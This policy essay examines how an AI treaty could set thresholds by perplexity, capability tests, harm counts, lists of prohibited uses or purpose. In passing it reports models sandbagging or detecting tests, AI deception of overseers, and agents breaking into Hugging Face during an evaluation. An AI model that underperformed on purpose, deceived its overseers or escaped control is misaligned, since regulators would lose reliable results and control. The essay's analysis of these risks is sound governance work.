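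Scores from different companies are also hard to compare, because the companies use different data and divide text into tokens differently. Lambert, in *Perplexity of a probability distribution*, notes that changing the size of a model's vocabulary can by itself lower its perplexity. If the negative logarithms for a whole text add up to 80 and the text is divided into 100 tokens, the score is 0.80. If another company's software divides the same text into 115 tokens and the total stays at 80, the score is 0.70. The second model has predicted the text no better than the first, yet it appears to be at the edge of Pachocki's next range. Dividing by the number of characters would remove this distortion, but not the differences in training data. A model trained mostly on code would still look better on a code test than its general ability warrants.

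Pachocki also accepts that perplexity does not correspond to any task that people care about. The case for watching it is that new abilities have appeared as it fell, but according to thezvi, the AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which score. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows that a more confident model can score better on perplexity while being less accurate. For example, a model that always ranks the correct token first, but gives it a probability of only 0.5, scores 0.69. Another model might give the correct token 0.95 three times out of four, and 0.2 the fourth time, when it prefers a wrong one. It gets a better score of 0.44.

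The last caveat is that nobody knows the lowest possible score, which is above 0 because some text is unpredictable. If the floor for a given test were 0.60, GPT-4's score of 0.91 would be 0.31 above it, and a fall to 0.80 would close about a third of that gap. A fall from 0.70 to 0.65, less than half as large, would close half of the remaining gap. Pachocki expects small gains near the floor to bring larger leaps in ability, so evenly spaced limits would permit ever larger ones.

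Outside reactions were fairly warm. Ajeya Cotra of METR called perplexity a natural metric for setting limits. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but does not rule it out, since OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. Microsoft's AI chief made a point about comparing companies, according to PYMNTS. None of the other companies had published comparable figures when Hindustan Times reported the proposal.

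On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, went further in *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people", which the industry could relax as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each capability threshold, starting with how well people can monitor the models. The post recommends basing the thresholds on perplexity, alongside other evaluations, but gives no number. Altman described the limits as a "high-level idea" whose details will matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

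A limit "relative to people" does not work very well with OpenAI's code sample, because it needs a human score for comparison and OpenAI has not published one. Without that score, the treaty would again have to say in words how much smarter than people is too much.

### What a low score proves

A model that breaks into a well-defended network during a test has shown that it can, but a failure may only mean that the tester ran the test badly. Under a capability threshold, a developer avoids the treaty's duties when its model fails, so failures are the results that inspectors most need to trust.

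A model's test score can depend heavily on the harness, the software that connects the model to the test and manages what it can see and remember. ARC-AGI-3 is a test made up of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs it, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and, on the same day, 99.9% with one that used memory-management features designed by OpenAI. If a treaty set its threshold at 80% on this test, Astra would be exempt with the first harness and covered with the second, so a government that wanted the exemption could choose the first.

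Chance also makes test results unreliable near the threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a model that succeeds at 55% of tasks in the long run would score below it about one time in seven on a test of 100 independent tasks. Two honest governments could easily disagree about whether the model crosses the threshold, and a dishonest one could repeat the test until it got the result it wanted.

The parties could deal with much of this by agreeing on a test set and specifying the harness, tools, number of attempts and amount of extra training that testers must try. But the more exactly they specify these, the sooner the test becomes outdated, because users keep finding better ways to draw abilities out of a model. A rule requiring testers to use the best available method would last longer, but the parties would then argue about which method was best.

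Tests also stop distinguishing good models from better ones once scores approach the maximum. Pachocki notes that models had largely saturated the benchmarks of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 period by the time of GPT-4. This doesn't matter if a treaty only sets one fixed level, but parties that want successive limits, as OpenAI does, would need a harder test for each one.

Keeping tests secret also makes their results harder to verify. Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5* explains that public test questions, or close variants, often appear in training data, so models' scores partly reflect memory. OpenAI therefore tests its models on private code that it keeps out of the training data. But others cannot repeat a private test, and InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report, notes that third parties cannot verify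 OpenAI's figures. An international body could hold a secret test set and run it on every country's models. Governments might hesitate to contribute to it, since a good test of weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

A model may also behave differently when it detects a test. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of when developers are evaluating or training them, according to Free Press Journal. OpenAI's framework lists sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, among its research topics. If a model sandbags, a government could run every agreed test in good faith and still report a false result. Perplexity may be less vulnerable to sandbagging because it is calculated from the probabilities a model assigns to a fixed text, not from its performance on a task. However, a developer could still submit a weaker version of the model.

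Outside evaluators would make deliberate under-testing harder. OpenAI and Anthropic set a small precedent in the summer of 2025, when they ran their own safety tests on each other's models, but both companies are American and the models were already public. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since proposed much closer access. His outline for legislation, published on 30 November, includes independent testing, power for the government to block unsafe models, and evaluators inside companies with "employee-like access" (Common Dreams, 2026). Between rival states, such access would mean letting foreign officials work for months beside the unreleased models of another country's leading laboratories. Governments would probably treat some of those models as military secrets.

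Even full access might not be enough. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, argue in reply to Amodei that nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. They fear that approving models one by one would let companies continue dangerous work with official endorsement. Their objection also applies to a treaty, because a certificate from an international body would carry more weight than a company's own report.

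A treaty could set its threshold well below the level of ability that causes concern, so that it still covers a model whose abilities testers have underestimated. There may be little room for this with perplexity, on which lower scores mean better prediction. If the parties feared the 0.68 to 0.70 range and set the limit at 0.75, OpenAI's model at 0.76 would already be close to it, and newer models may be past it. A margin in the domain tests would bring more ordinary software under the treaty, because the skills they measure have legitimate uses. OpenAI expects some of the greatest benefits of AI to come from the same biological, cybersecurity and research abilities that it tracks as dangers. With a low enough threshold, a treaty meant for weapons would cover the tools that laboratories use to develop vaccines and that companies use to find flaws in their own systems.

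## Defining the risk by the harm it could cause

A vaccine laboratory and a terrorist could use the same AI tool, so a capability threshold that covers one also covers the other. A harm trigger is instead based on the result, measured in deaths, injuries or damage.

People who fear AI mostly fear mass death and economic ruin. A clause about deaths and damage describes that fear directly, and a member of parliament can understand it without learning technical measures such as FLOPs. The wording should also survive technical change, because a threshold of fifty deaths can apply to a language model or to a kind of system nobody has invented yet. It also excludes harmless AI, such as spellcheckers, without listing exemptions, because nobody foresees these systems causing that many deaths.

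California's law on frontier models, SB 53, requires a state department to report every year on whether the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer need updating, according to the text in the AGORA archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The review doesn't cover the definition of catastrophic risk, so legislators seem to have trusted that wording to last.

### The American numbers

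SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to harm above a certain size. The harm must either kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause property losses above $1 billion. It must also arise from a single incident in which the model does one of these things:

- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
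- carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight;
- evades the control of its developer or user.

Information that is already public in much the same form doesn't count, and neither does lawful activity by the federal government.

These numbers came out of bargaining. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, was a stricter version of the same law, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). For most of the harms it listed, SB 1047 required either an unspecified number of "mass casualties" or at least $500 million in damage. An early draft of SB 53 set the threshold at 100 people, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. New York's RAISE Act also began at 100, according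 to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). In March 2026, New York's governor signed an amendment that adopted California's wording.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Harm threshold | Time to report an incident |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (California) | Vetoed in 2024 | "Mass casualties", or at least $500 million | 72 hours |
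| SB 53 (California) | In force | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | 15 days |
| RAISE Act (New York), first version | Replaced | 100 people, or $1 billion | 72 hours |
| RAISE Act, final version | In force from 1 January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| FRONTIER Act (US Congress) | Bill | Same as SB 53 | 72 hours |
| Anthropic's draft (US Congress) | Private draft | Same numbers | 72 hours, for outside evaluators who find an imminent risk |

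The final text of the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* does not count a fall in the value of shares as damage to property. If an AI system shut a listed company's factory for a day, causing $5 million of damage, and the company's shares then lost $2 billion in value, only the $5 million would count. California's definition covers "tangible or intangible property" and leaves it unclear whether the fall in share value would count.

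Fifty deaths is a low bar for a catastrophe. A single airliner crash can kill more people than that, and Chin's "several million fatalities" is tens of thousands of times higher. The low figure makes sense in laws that mainly require companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, but many governments would probably consider a treaty excessive if it banned a technology at that threshold.

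The harm definition in California's SB 53 does not by itself determine who must comply. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* puts the number of companies affected at five to eight. A small virology model could therefore help kill a thousand people without being covered, so the law still has the weakness of a compute threshold.

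### Two thresholds and the word "or"

In October 2026 Politico reported that Anthropic had been circulating a draft federal bill in Congress. The draft would let the government block a model only if serious harm was both foreseeable and imminent. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, that harm would have to exceed $1 billion in damages "or" leave over 50 people dead or badly hurt. The law firm Baker Botts' summary, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), also joins the two thresholds with "or", as does the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a rival bill that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July.

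If the clause required both deaths and property damage, it would miss the cases that worry people most. An engineered virus could kill thousands without damaging any property, and an attack on payment systems could cause billions of dollars in losses without killing anyone.

Two 1977 treaties use similar criteria for environmental harm, but one joins them with "or" and the other with "and". The Environmental Modification Convention bans hostile manipulation of the environment with "widespread, long-lasting or severe" effects, so meeting one criterion is enough. The First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions prohibits methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe" damage to the environment, so severe damage over a small area doesn't breach that rule.

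Anthropic's draft is narrower than SB 53 in other ways. The risk must come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control, so help with a chemical or nuclear weapon would not count. The risk must also be imminent.

### Before the harm and after it

A harm threshold can apply ex post, creating a duty to notify others, investigate or pay compensation once the harm has happened. It can also apply ex ante and require prevention when somebody foresees the harm.

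An ex post rule is much easier to apply, because officials can count the dead and assess the damage, but for catastrophe it may come too late. Baker Botts notes that no incident recently disclosed by a leading laboratory has caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths. A rule that waited for harm on that scale would not have applied to anything so far, and its first case could be irreversible. An investigation could not undo a permanent loss of control over an AI system, for example. Compensation also has limits. A $10 trillion disaster would bankrupt any company, so a developer has little reason to care whether a disaster costs $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

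A rule that applies before harm occurs can help prevent it, but officials can't yet measure the harm. They must either use a proxy, such as compute or a test score, or accept someone's forecast. SB 53 does both. Compute and revenue determine which companies must comply, and each large developer sets its own thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assesses its own models against them.

Under the FRONTIER Act, independent organisations licensed by the Commerce Department would judge whether the very largest developers keep risk at an acceptable level. Risk is acceptable if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. Suppose a model's expected benefits are $20 billion, but it could enable an attack that kills a million people. If each life is valued at $10 million, the attack would cost $10 trillion, so the benefits outweigh the risk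 only if the chance of an attack is below 0.2%. An assessor who puts the chance at 0.1% would pass the model, and one who puts it at 0.5% would fail it. There is no record of past AI catastrophes to show which estimate is right.

The word "imminent" makes the forecaster's task harder. The FRONTIER Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as "present or impending", which gives little guidance. Once a company has published a model's parameters, it cannot withdraw them, and an attacker may take years to use them. The harm might therefore be foreseeable but not imminent on the day of release, when blocking the model would do the most good.

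Critics of Anthropic's draft focused on this power to block models. Only the Commerce Department could use it, by asking a federal judge in Washington, and no other federal agency could suspend a model. Hashim (2026) writes in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that this arguably makes it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. CNA's report gives that some support, since in June the government had forced Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, quoted by Zvi in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, also thinks the emergency power is weaker than the FRONTIER Act's. He adds that narrow powers may be sensible for people who don't trust a president to use broad ones fairly, a concern that would be stronger between rival states.

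On 20 October Anthropic said it would revise the draft, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the aim was to let a court block a model with "dangerous capabilities and insufficient safeguards", in a statement that Zvi reprints in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. A judge could apply this capability test without deciding whether 50 deaths were imminent.

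### Europe's definition without a number

The European Union's AI Act defines "systemic risk" without giving a figure for deaths or damage. The term means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the Union's market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

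The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk covers far more than the American wording, including damage that builds up slowly, but it is too vague to apply by itself. The Act therefore presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP belongs in the regulated class. A code of practice under the Act lists the risks that developers must assess, which Chin gives as cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. The European Commission can settle doubtful cases, subject to the EU's courts. The phrase "systemic risk" would be less useful in a treaty that lacked similar institutions to interpret it.

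### Agreed meanings in the Environmental Modification Convention

Negotiators of the 1977 convention faced the same choice between adjectives and numbers. They kept the adjectives in the treaty and put agreed understandings of what they meant in the negotiating record. "Widespread" means covering an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means lasting months, or about a season. "Severe" means involving serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, natural and economic resources or other assets.

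The first two would help an inspector, who can measure an area and a period of time. The third mostly swaps one adjective for others, but an AI treaty would need it most, because a cyberattack may be over in an hour and have no area.

A threshold can also seem to permit any harm that falls below it. During the negotiations, several states, including Mexico, objected that the convention would implicitly accept environmental warfare below the threshold. Anthropic's draft has drawn a similar complaint. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Writes Its Own Rules for Shutting Down AI* points out that a model could pose a foreseeable risk of $900 million in damage and still fall below the threshold for intervention.

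The convention is only weak evidence that such wording works. The wording has not changed since the convention took effect in 1978, but states have hardly had to apply it because the large-scale environmental warfare the negotiators feared has not become practical.

### Small harms, slow harms and poorer countries

Many small harms can add up to more than a single large harm. If criminals used an AI system to steal $50,000 from each of 40,000 people, the total loss would be $2 billion. Under SB 53, each theft would probably be a separate incident and fall far below the threshold. An earlier version of the bill covered harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Under that wording, the whole fraud could have counted as one scheme.

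Adding up every separate harm would make the definition too broad. Suppose 500 million people ask a chatbot for medical advice, and its mistakes kill 100 of them each year. That is twice the Californian threshold, yet the chatbot may save many more people than it kills. The words "scheme" and "course of conduct" are a sensible compromise because they require something to connect the separate harms, such as one criminal group or one plan.

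A harm threshold works poorly for slow harms. Chin describes second-order effects, such as mass unemployment from automation that later leads to political instability. Such a process has no single date, and historians would disagree about how much of it AI caused. A "single incident" rule excludes it. The European definition can include it, but it would be hard to say when the duty began.

Measuring harm in dollars also gives more protection to rich countries. If an attack destroyed 10,000 homes worth $200,000 each, the damage would be $2 billion. In a country where similar homes cost $20,000, the damage would be $200 million, though the same number of families would be homeless. The same dollar loss is also a larger share of a smaller economy. A loss of $1 billion would be about a seventh of annual output in Barbados, which produces roughly $7 billion a year, but about 0.003% in the United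 States.

A treaty could set the threshold at $1 billion or 1% of national output, whichever is lower. For Barbados that would be about $70 million, which a cyberattack on one large bank might reach. That seems right for a duty to notify other governments but too low for a ban. The treaty could instead count people, as with deaths, for example by covering any incident that leaves 100,000 people without water or electricity for a week. Such a figure means the same in every country and isn't affected by inflation, which at 3% a year would halve the value of $1 billion in about 23 years.

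### When to tell other governments

Notification needs a lower threshold than prohibition, because a near miss can reveal a danger while there is still time to act. The American texts partly reflect this. In California, developers must report a loss of control that causes a single death or injury. They must also report a model that deceives them to get around controls, if the deception shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. The FRONTIER Act would make any loss of control reportable, even if nobody were hurt.

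The break-in at Hugging Face in July 2026, for example, injured nobody, so under SB 53 a duty to report it would probably depend on the rule about deception. That rule excludes behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. OpenAI's agents were in an evaluation at the time, and lawyers could argue about what it was designed to elicit. Under the FRONTIER Act, the only question would be whether OpenAI had lost control of the model.

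The obvious model for an agreement between states is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident. Governments adopted it in September 1986, five months after the Chernobyl disaster, which the Soviet Union had acknowledged only after a Swedish power station detected the fallout. The convention lists the facilities and activities it covers, such as reactors and waste stores. It applies when an accident there releases radioactive material, or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and "could be of radiological safety significance for another State". It sets no threshold for deaths or damage. The state concerned must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, directly or through the International Atomic Energy Agency, and give the time, place and nature of the accident.

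An AI treaty could copy most of this. It could list the systems covered, list events such as the theft of a model's parameters or an AI agent entering outside computers without authorisation, and require notice whenever an event might affect another country. That last condition would need tighter wording than it has in the nuclear convention. Wind and distance limit where fallout goes, but an agent loose on the internet could reach any country within seconds, so nearly every incident might affect another country. Parties might limit the duty to notify to incidents in which the agent had entered a system abroad or the developer could no longer stop it.

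AI accidents are harder for other states to detect than nuclear ones. Sweden could measure radiation from Chernobyl on its own territory, but a government may be unable to tell that an intruder in its networks is an AI agent, or whose it is. An AI convention would therefore depend more on the honesty of the state where the accident began.

Leaders from 20 countries and the European Union signed a declaration in September 2026 calling on governments to report serious incidents to one another, according to The Tribune. The United States and China didn't sign it, and it is still unclear what they would have to tell each other through their own channel. They would also need to agree on a deadline. California allows 15 days, which may suit a regulator compiling records, but a government trying to stop an agent from spreading through its networks would need to know within hours.

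## Listing prohibited uses

Under a harm trigger, officials must count or forecast deaths. Drafters can avoid this by listing the acts they want to forbid, as a criminal code forbids arson without saying how large the fire must be. Campaigners call the listed acts red lines.

A short list of prohibited uses is easy to read and hard to interpret broadly. A government that promises not to let AI launch nuclear weapons has not agreed to open its data centres. Governments can also agree on a list while disagreeing about the risks. One may fear that AI will escape human control, and another may think this is science fiction and worry about terrorists, but both can sign a ban on using AI to help people make nerve gas. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign run by two non-profit groups, describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". Its text never mentions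 human extinction, a term that the organisers expected to put off heads of state.

### Four lists

The shortest list has one item, and it appears in a press summary rather than a treaty. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024) recorded that the two leaders, who met in Lima on 16 November 2024, affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it the first such statement by the two countries, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024). The Chinese government's summary made the same point, Dawn reported.

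In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a longer list in Beijing. The computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao attended. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines: self-copying or self-improvement without human approval, power seeking, help with weapons of mass destruction, serious cyberattacks, and deception of designers or regulators. The scientists presented it to senior Chinese officials, who were enthusiastic, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024).

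The Global Call followed in September 2025, at the UN General Assembly. Its signatories, now more than 300 prominent figures, ask governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026. The text they signed doesn't specify any red lines. The campaign's website gives ten examples without endorsing any, and leaves the definitions to scientists and diplomats.

Only the European Union's list is law. Article 5 of the AI Act has prohibited eight practices since 2 February 2025, including harmful manipulation and social scoring (rating people by their behaviour). Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* describes two additions that have applied since 2 December 2026. They cover AI-generated intimate images of people who haven't consented, and child sexual abuse material. None of Article 5's prohibitions concern weapons or mass casualties.

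### Acts, behaviours and abilities

The lists mix restrictions on what people do with AI, what an AI system does, and what it is able to do.

| Item | Who listed it | What the wording restricts |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear launch without human control | Biden and Xi; Global Call | Act by people |
| Killing with autonomous weapons without meaningful human control | Global Call | Act by people |
| Social scoring | Global Call; European Union | Act by people |
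| Harmful manipulation | European Union | Act by people |
| Sexual images of children | Global Call; European Union | Act by people, including the sale of a system |
| Mass manipulation by systems more persuasive than human experts | Global Call | Act by people, above a capability threshold |
| Undue increase in the system's own power and influence | Beijing scientists | Behaviour of a system |
| Self-copying or self-improvement without approval | Beijing scientists; Global Call | Capability threshold |
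| Help with weapons of mass destruction | Beijing scientists; Global Call | Capability threshold |
| Serious cyberattacks | Beijing scientists; Global Call | Capability threshold |
| Deception of designers or regulators | Beijing scientists | Capability threshold |
| A system that people cannot switch off after losing control | Global Call | Property of a system |

Four of the five Beijing items are capability thresholds. Three describe things no AI system should "be able to" do, and the one on weapons prohibits systems that "substantially increase the ability" of people to design them, which is a test of marginal uplift. On a natural reading, the Beijing wording may already cover Mythos 5 without its safeguards, whose uplift Anthropic judged significant but below its own threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

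The Global Call's examples have a similar problem. The campaign classifies cyberattacks as behaviours, but one version of that item covers systems that find and exploit unknown software flaws faster than defenders can fix them. Inspectors would have to measure the system's skill and the defenders' speed, and both keep changing.

A treaty clause can restrict a model's abilities or its behaviour. A model that knows how to make a toxin and reliably refuses to explain it would break a ban on the ability but comply with a ban on the behaviour. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, favours behavioural rules, under which developers must show in advance that a system will never cross the line, even when a user tries to trick it. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, agreed in Venice in September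 2024, puts a similar duty on developers. The OECD post says developers of today's language models probably cannot prove this. If so, a rule about a few forbidden behaviours, taken literally, would keep nearly every current chatbot off the market. The post accepts that developers might have to design safer systems, but a government that thought it was signing a narrow ban might not accept this.

Even the nuclear sentence is less clear than it looks. The campaign's website says the two countries have already agreed to keep AI out of nuclear launch authority and "critical command-and-control decisions", but the readout mentions only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Command and control also includes communications, intelligence and early warning, and SIPRI (2025), the Stockholm peace research institute, notes that AI could enhance some of these functions. If an AI system wrongly reported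 200 incoming missiles, leaving a president ten minutes to respond, the president would still make the decision and the understanding would hold, even though the error may have determined the outcome.

### One ban, drafted twice

Most of the lists about catastrophe include help with mass-casualty weapons, so it is a fair item on which to test the drafting. A loose version, close to the Global Call's example, might read:

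> No party shall allow the deployment of an AI system that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction.

A tight version could borrow the OECD post's phrase "detailed, actionable assistance" and describe a person's act:

> Each party shall make it a crime for any person knowingly to use an AI system to obtain or supply detailed, actionable instructions for producing or releasing a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon, except in work licensed by a national authority.

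| Case | Does the loose draft apply? | Does the tight draft apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A terrorist gets steps for growing and spreading a pathogen from a chatbot | Yes | Yes |
| A group with a stolen nerve agent asks how to spread it through a building | Doubtful, since the weapon already exists | Yes |
| A group splits its project into 40 harmless-looking questions | Yes | Doubtful, since no answer is a set of instructions |
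| A company publishes the parameters of a model that could give the instructions | Probably | No, unless it knows what a user intends |
| An AI agent works out a weapon design without anyone asking | Yes | No, since no person acts knowingly |
| A government uses AI in its own weapons programme | Yes | No, if it licenses itself |
| A student asks a chatbot how bacteria multiply | Arguably | No |
| A vaccine laboratory predicts how a virus will mutate | Arguably | No, or it holds a licence |
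| A safety researcher asks a model for the instructions to see whether it refuses | No, if nobody has deployed the model | Yes, if the model answers and the researcher has no licence |

The loose draft covers too much lawful work. Boulanin, Palayer and Ovink (2025), in *Addressing the Risks That Civilian AI Poses to International Peace and Security*, note that many, if not most, peaceful AI applications can serve harmful ends. A translation program, for example, facilitates weapons development if someone uses it to translate a weapons manual. Governments wouldn't ban translation programs, so each would privately decide how much help counts as "facilitating", and the ban's meaning would vary between countries. Nuclear-armed states would also be unlikely to sign a text that kept AI out of their own weapons work.

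The narrow draft would not affect students or most vaccine researchers, but it misses the cases that most distinguish AI from a chemistry textbook: published models, agents acting on their own, and answers that are harmless individually but dangerous together. It would also put professional safeguard testers at legal risk, because they have to ask a model for dangerous instructions to find out whether it provides them. A licence could protect staff at the large laboratories, but an academic in a country with no licensing office would have to stop testing or risk prosecution.

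Drafters could replace "knowingly" with "knowing, or having good reason to suspect". This might cover a company that publishes a model after its own tests show that the model gives such instructions, but also a university that shares a biology model whose uses it can't fully predict. With either wording, drafters have to choose between catching careless suppliers and protecting ordinary ones.

### Dangers nobody has listed

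Drafters can forbid only what they have thought of. The Beijing scientists called their list "non-exhaustive" and promised to add to it, and the World Economic Forum (2025) makes the same reservation about red lines in general. Additions can be slow. The European Union has a standing parliament that can amend its laws, yet its new bans began to apply 22 months after the original eight. Parties to a treaty would need a procedure for adding items, and a new danger would remain lawful until they used it.

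A list can also miss a danger that its drafters did foresee. None of the campaign's ten examples or the five Beijing items clearly covers the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The Beijing item on hacking covers systems able to carry out attacks "resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm", and one break-in doesn't show whether the agents could have done that much damage. One of the campaign's examples is the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure, but lawyers could argue about whether a website for sharing AI models is critical infrastructure and whether an escape from a test is a release.

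The World Economic Forum's example of a red line, "breaking into computer systems", would cover the incident. It would also cover companies that use AI agents to attack their own networks to find weak points, unless the drafters added the word "unauthorised".

### Acts that leave no trace

Article 5 gives some idea of how successful enforcement works. *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that people can complain to national authorities or go to court, and that a company that breaks the ban risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover. On the day the new bans began, the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. Officials can look for these apps because somebody has to advertise them, and victims may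 find the images.

Someone who uses AI to design a weapon does it in secret, and there is no victim until the attack. A company that runs a model on its own servers can scan what people ask. Suppose a service answers a billion questions a day, ten of them from people building weapons, and its filter catches nine of the ten while wrongly flagging one innocent question in 100,000. It would flag about 10,000 innocent questions a day, so only about one flagged question in 1,100 would come from someone building a weapon. The company's staff could review that many, but a foreign inspector would be reading thousands of strangers' conversations to find a handful of offenders. If the user downloads the model and runs it at home, the company has no questions to scan.

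The nuclear understanding is even harder to check. Inspectors would need to see the software and procedures of another country's nuclear command, which are among its most closely guarded secrets. The promise also concerns a decision that may never arise.

### How cheap agreement is

The talks on autonomous weapons in Geneva suggest that a list of prohibited uses could be politically difficult to agree on. According to Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026), nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules adopted quickly in November 2026, but arms producers including the United States, Israel and Russia objected, and the forum needs every member's agreement. The Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026) reports that seven countries had proposed opening negotiations on a rule book but got only an extension of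 the talks to 2028.

The difference is probably that neither Biden nor Xi wanted to hand a nuclear launch decision to a machine, whereas several armies want autonomous weapons and some already use partly autonomous ones. Governments can easily agree on a red line that nobody powerful wants to cross. Such a red line still has some value, since governments' interests can change, but a list that wins quick agreement may contain little that would alter anyone's plans.

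This autumn, governments have mostly pursued measures other than a list of prohibited uses. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the declaration world leaders signed in September calls for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible oversight body. In November, at a meeting led by France, a smaller group of governments and seven companies backed independent evaluations and better incident reports. *International security of the AI* (Libnanews, 2026) notes that the French communiqué gave no timetable or sanctions. With less than a month left before the Global Call's deadline, states had not agreed on an international list.

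### What existing law can supply

Defenders of lists can reply that most of the forbidden acts are already crimes, so courts would have existing law to work from. The European ban on child sexual abuse material takes its definition from a 2011 directive, in a clause reprinted in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026). The Beijing statement refers to the conventions on biological and chemical weapons. Drafters who borrow from them get wording that governments have already accepted, along with decades of argument about what it means.

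New wording needs explaining even when it is short. The European Commission published its *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) two days after the first bans began to apply, and its draft guidelines for the new bans are open for comment until January 2027. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, says in *Prohibited practices* that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment, which a treaty might have nobody to make.

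If the act is already a crime, though, an AI clause has to add something. The European law adds a duty on suppliers, because Article 5 forbids placing a prohibited system on the market as well as using it. Kitson (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, explains that providers must build in adequate safeguards against making such images. Inspectors can test a safeguard before anyone commits a crime. But they are then judging a system again, with the difficulties of any capability test, and the list is no longer a simple catalogue of acts. The OECD post also points out that criminal penalties cannot deter behaviour that leads to an irreversible loss of human control.

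A stated norm can still have some value without inspection. If a general orders an engineer to connect an AI system to launch controls, the engineer can cite the 2024 understanding, and so can a foreign government that learns of the plan. Private red lines can have a similar effect. According to the Global Call's website, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove its restrictions on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War.

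The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, is the closest precedent for banning an act without creating an inspectorate. The campaign cites it as proof that rivals can agree. The convention helped make germ weapons something no government openly admits to having, but it did not stop the Soviet Union, one of its three depositary states, from running a vast secret weapons programme for years after it took effect.

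## Defining the risk by purpose, as the Chemical Weapons Convention does

The bans in the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention use a general-purpose criterion instead of a list of forbidden germs or poisons. They cover any germ or poison, even one nobody has thought of yet, unless it serves a peaceful or otherwise permitted purpose.

### Article II, step by step

Article II of the *Chemical Weapons Convention* treats every toxic chemical, and every precursor used to make one, as a weapon "except where intended for purposes not prohibited under this Convention".

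1. Is it a toxic chemical? The term covers any chemical whose action on life processes can kill, temporarily incapacitate or permanently harm people or animals. The definition sets no minimum toxicity, so it includes chlorine and many medicines.
2. Does the holder intend it for a permitted purpose? The article allows peaceful work such as industry, farming, research and medicine. It also allows protection against toxic chemicals, military uses that don't rely on poisoning anyone, and law enforcement, including riot control.
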